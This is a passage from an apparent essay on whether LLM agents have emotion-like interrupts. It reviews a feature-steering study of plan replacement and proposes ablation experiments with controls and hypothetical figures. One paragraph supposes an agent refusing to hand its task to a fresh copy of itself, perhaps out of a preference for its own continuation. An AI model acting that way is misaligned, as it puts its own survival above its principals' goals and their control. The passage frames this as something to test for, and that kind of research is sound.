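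*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) bears more closely on when an agent drops what it is doing. The researchers identified internal features related to valence, arousal and dominance (a sense of control), and adjusted each on a scale from −10 to 10. Their agent had one part that made plans, another that decided whether to replace them, and a third that carried them out. Compared with the neutral state, the agent replaced its plans 46.0 per cent less often with arousal at +3 and 23.2 per cent less often with valence at +6.

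Moderate arousal therefore made this agent more persistent, whereas in Simon's theory arousal tends to accompany a change of goal. The persistence doesn't seem to have been mere stubbornness, since the agent's overall success was highest at +3. However, the agent reconsidered its plan only at a set stage of its work, and a new plan served the same task. The features changed what the agent decided at that stage, and nothing in the experiment required it to decide at any other time.

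### Experiments that could separate the views

A direct experiment would remove an urgency signal a model has learned. Suppose an agent writes a long report while it looks after a server. Occasionally the server starts to run out of memory, and the agent has two minutes to restart it. The researchers train the agent until it reliably stops writing in time to restart the server, then look for internal features that become active after the fault appears and before the agent stops writing. They also give the scaffold its own alarm, which they can switch off.

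| What the researchers remove | If the agent still stops in time | If it stops too late |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold's alarm | The model can detect the need without it | The agent depended on the scaffold to notice |
| The model's urgency signal | The scaffold, or another part of the model, can do the job | The model's signal was necessary |

Removing parts of a network can do general damage, so the experiment needs a control. Sun and colleagues used a good one on a logic test. When they adjusted randomly chosen features instead of the emotional ones, performance varied 70.9 per cent less. Here the researchers would remove an equal number of random features and also ask the agent directly whether the server was short of memory.

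In a hypothetical result, the intact agent restarts the server in time in 90 cases out of 100, the agent without the random features in 87, and the agent without the urgency signal in 40. When asked, this last agent still reports the fault correctly in 95 cases. It would then be able to detect the fault but often fail to interrupt its task to fix it. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* draws the same distinction between a "cool" perception of an approaching car and the alarm that makes a person jump. This result would be strong evidence for an interrupt inside the model, though a functionalist who counts the scaffold as part of the agent would also have accepted an alarm raised by the scaffold.

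Another experiment would test whether emotion words add anything to urgency. The names "anger" and "fear" made no difference to Raïevsky and Michaud's foraging agents, but a language model has learned from human writing what terrified people do. Researchers could run the Bologna program twice, once with its original emotional reaction and once with "terrified" replaced by "priority 5 out of 5". If Mario dropped his plan equally often in both versions, urgency alone would explain the interruption. If he dropped it only when "terrified", the concept of fear would be having an effect beyond that of a priority number.

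Researchers could test whether the agent treats space in its context window as the task's need or its own by letting it hand its notes to a fresh copy of the model with an empty window. Suppose the agent knows that 80 tasks in 100 succeed if it continues and 90 succeed if it hands over. If it treats the space as the task's need, it will hand over. If it refuses, it is putting something else first, perhaps its own continuation or a habit of finishing what it starts. The researchers should therefore also ask it to make the same choice for another agent. If it recommends the handover for the other agent but refuses it for itself, the habit is a less likely explanation, though it might still be imitating characters in its training text who want to survive.

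Sloman's struggle needs a separate test. Researchers could tell an agent to ignore all warnings until it has finished its task, and then compare repeated warnings with neutral messages of the same length. Both would take up space and attention, so the warnings would have to reduce performance more than the neutral messages to suggest that they keep drawing the agent away from its task. The researchers could then make the task more important. If the agent has a filter like the nursemaid's, the warnings should disturb it less, as Simon expected of his hungry rat. An alarm with a fixed threshold in the scaffold would interrupt the agent as often as before.
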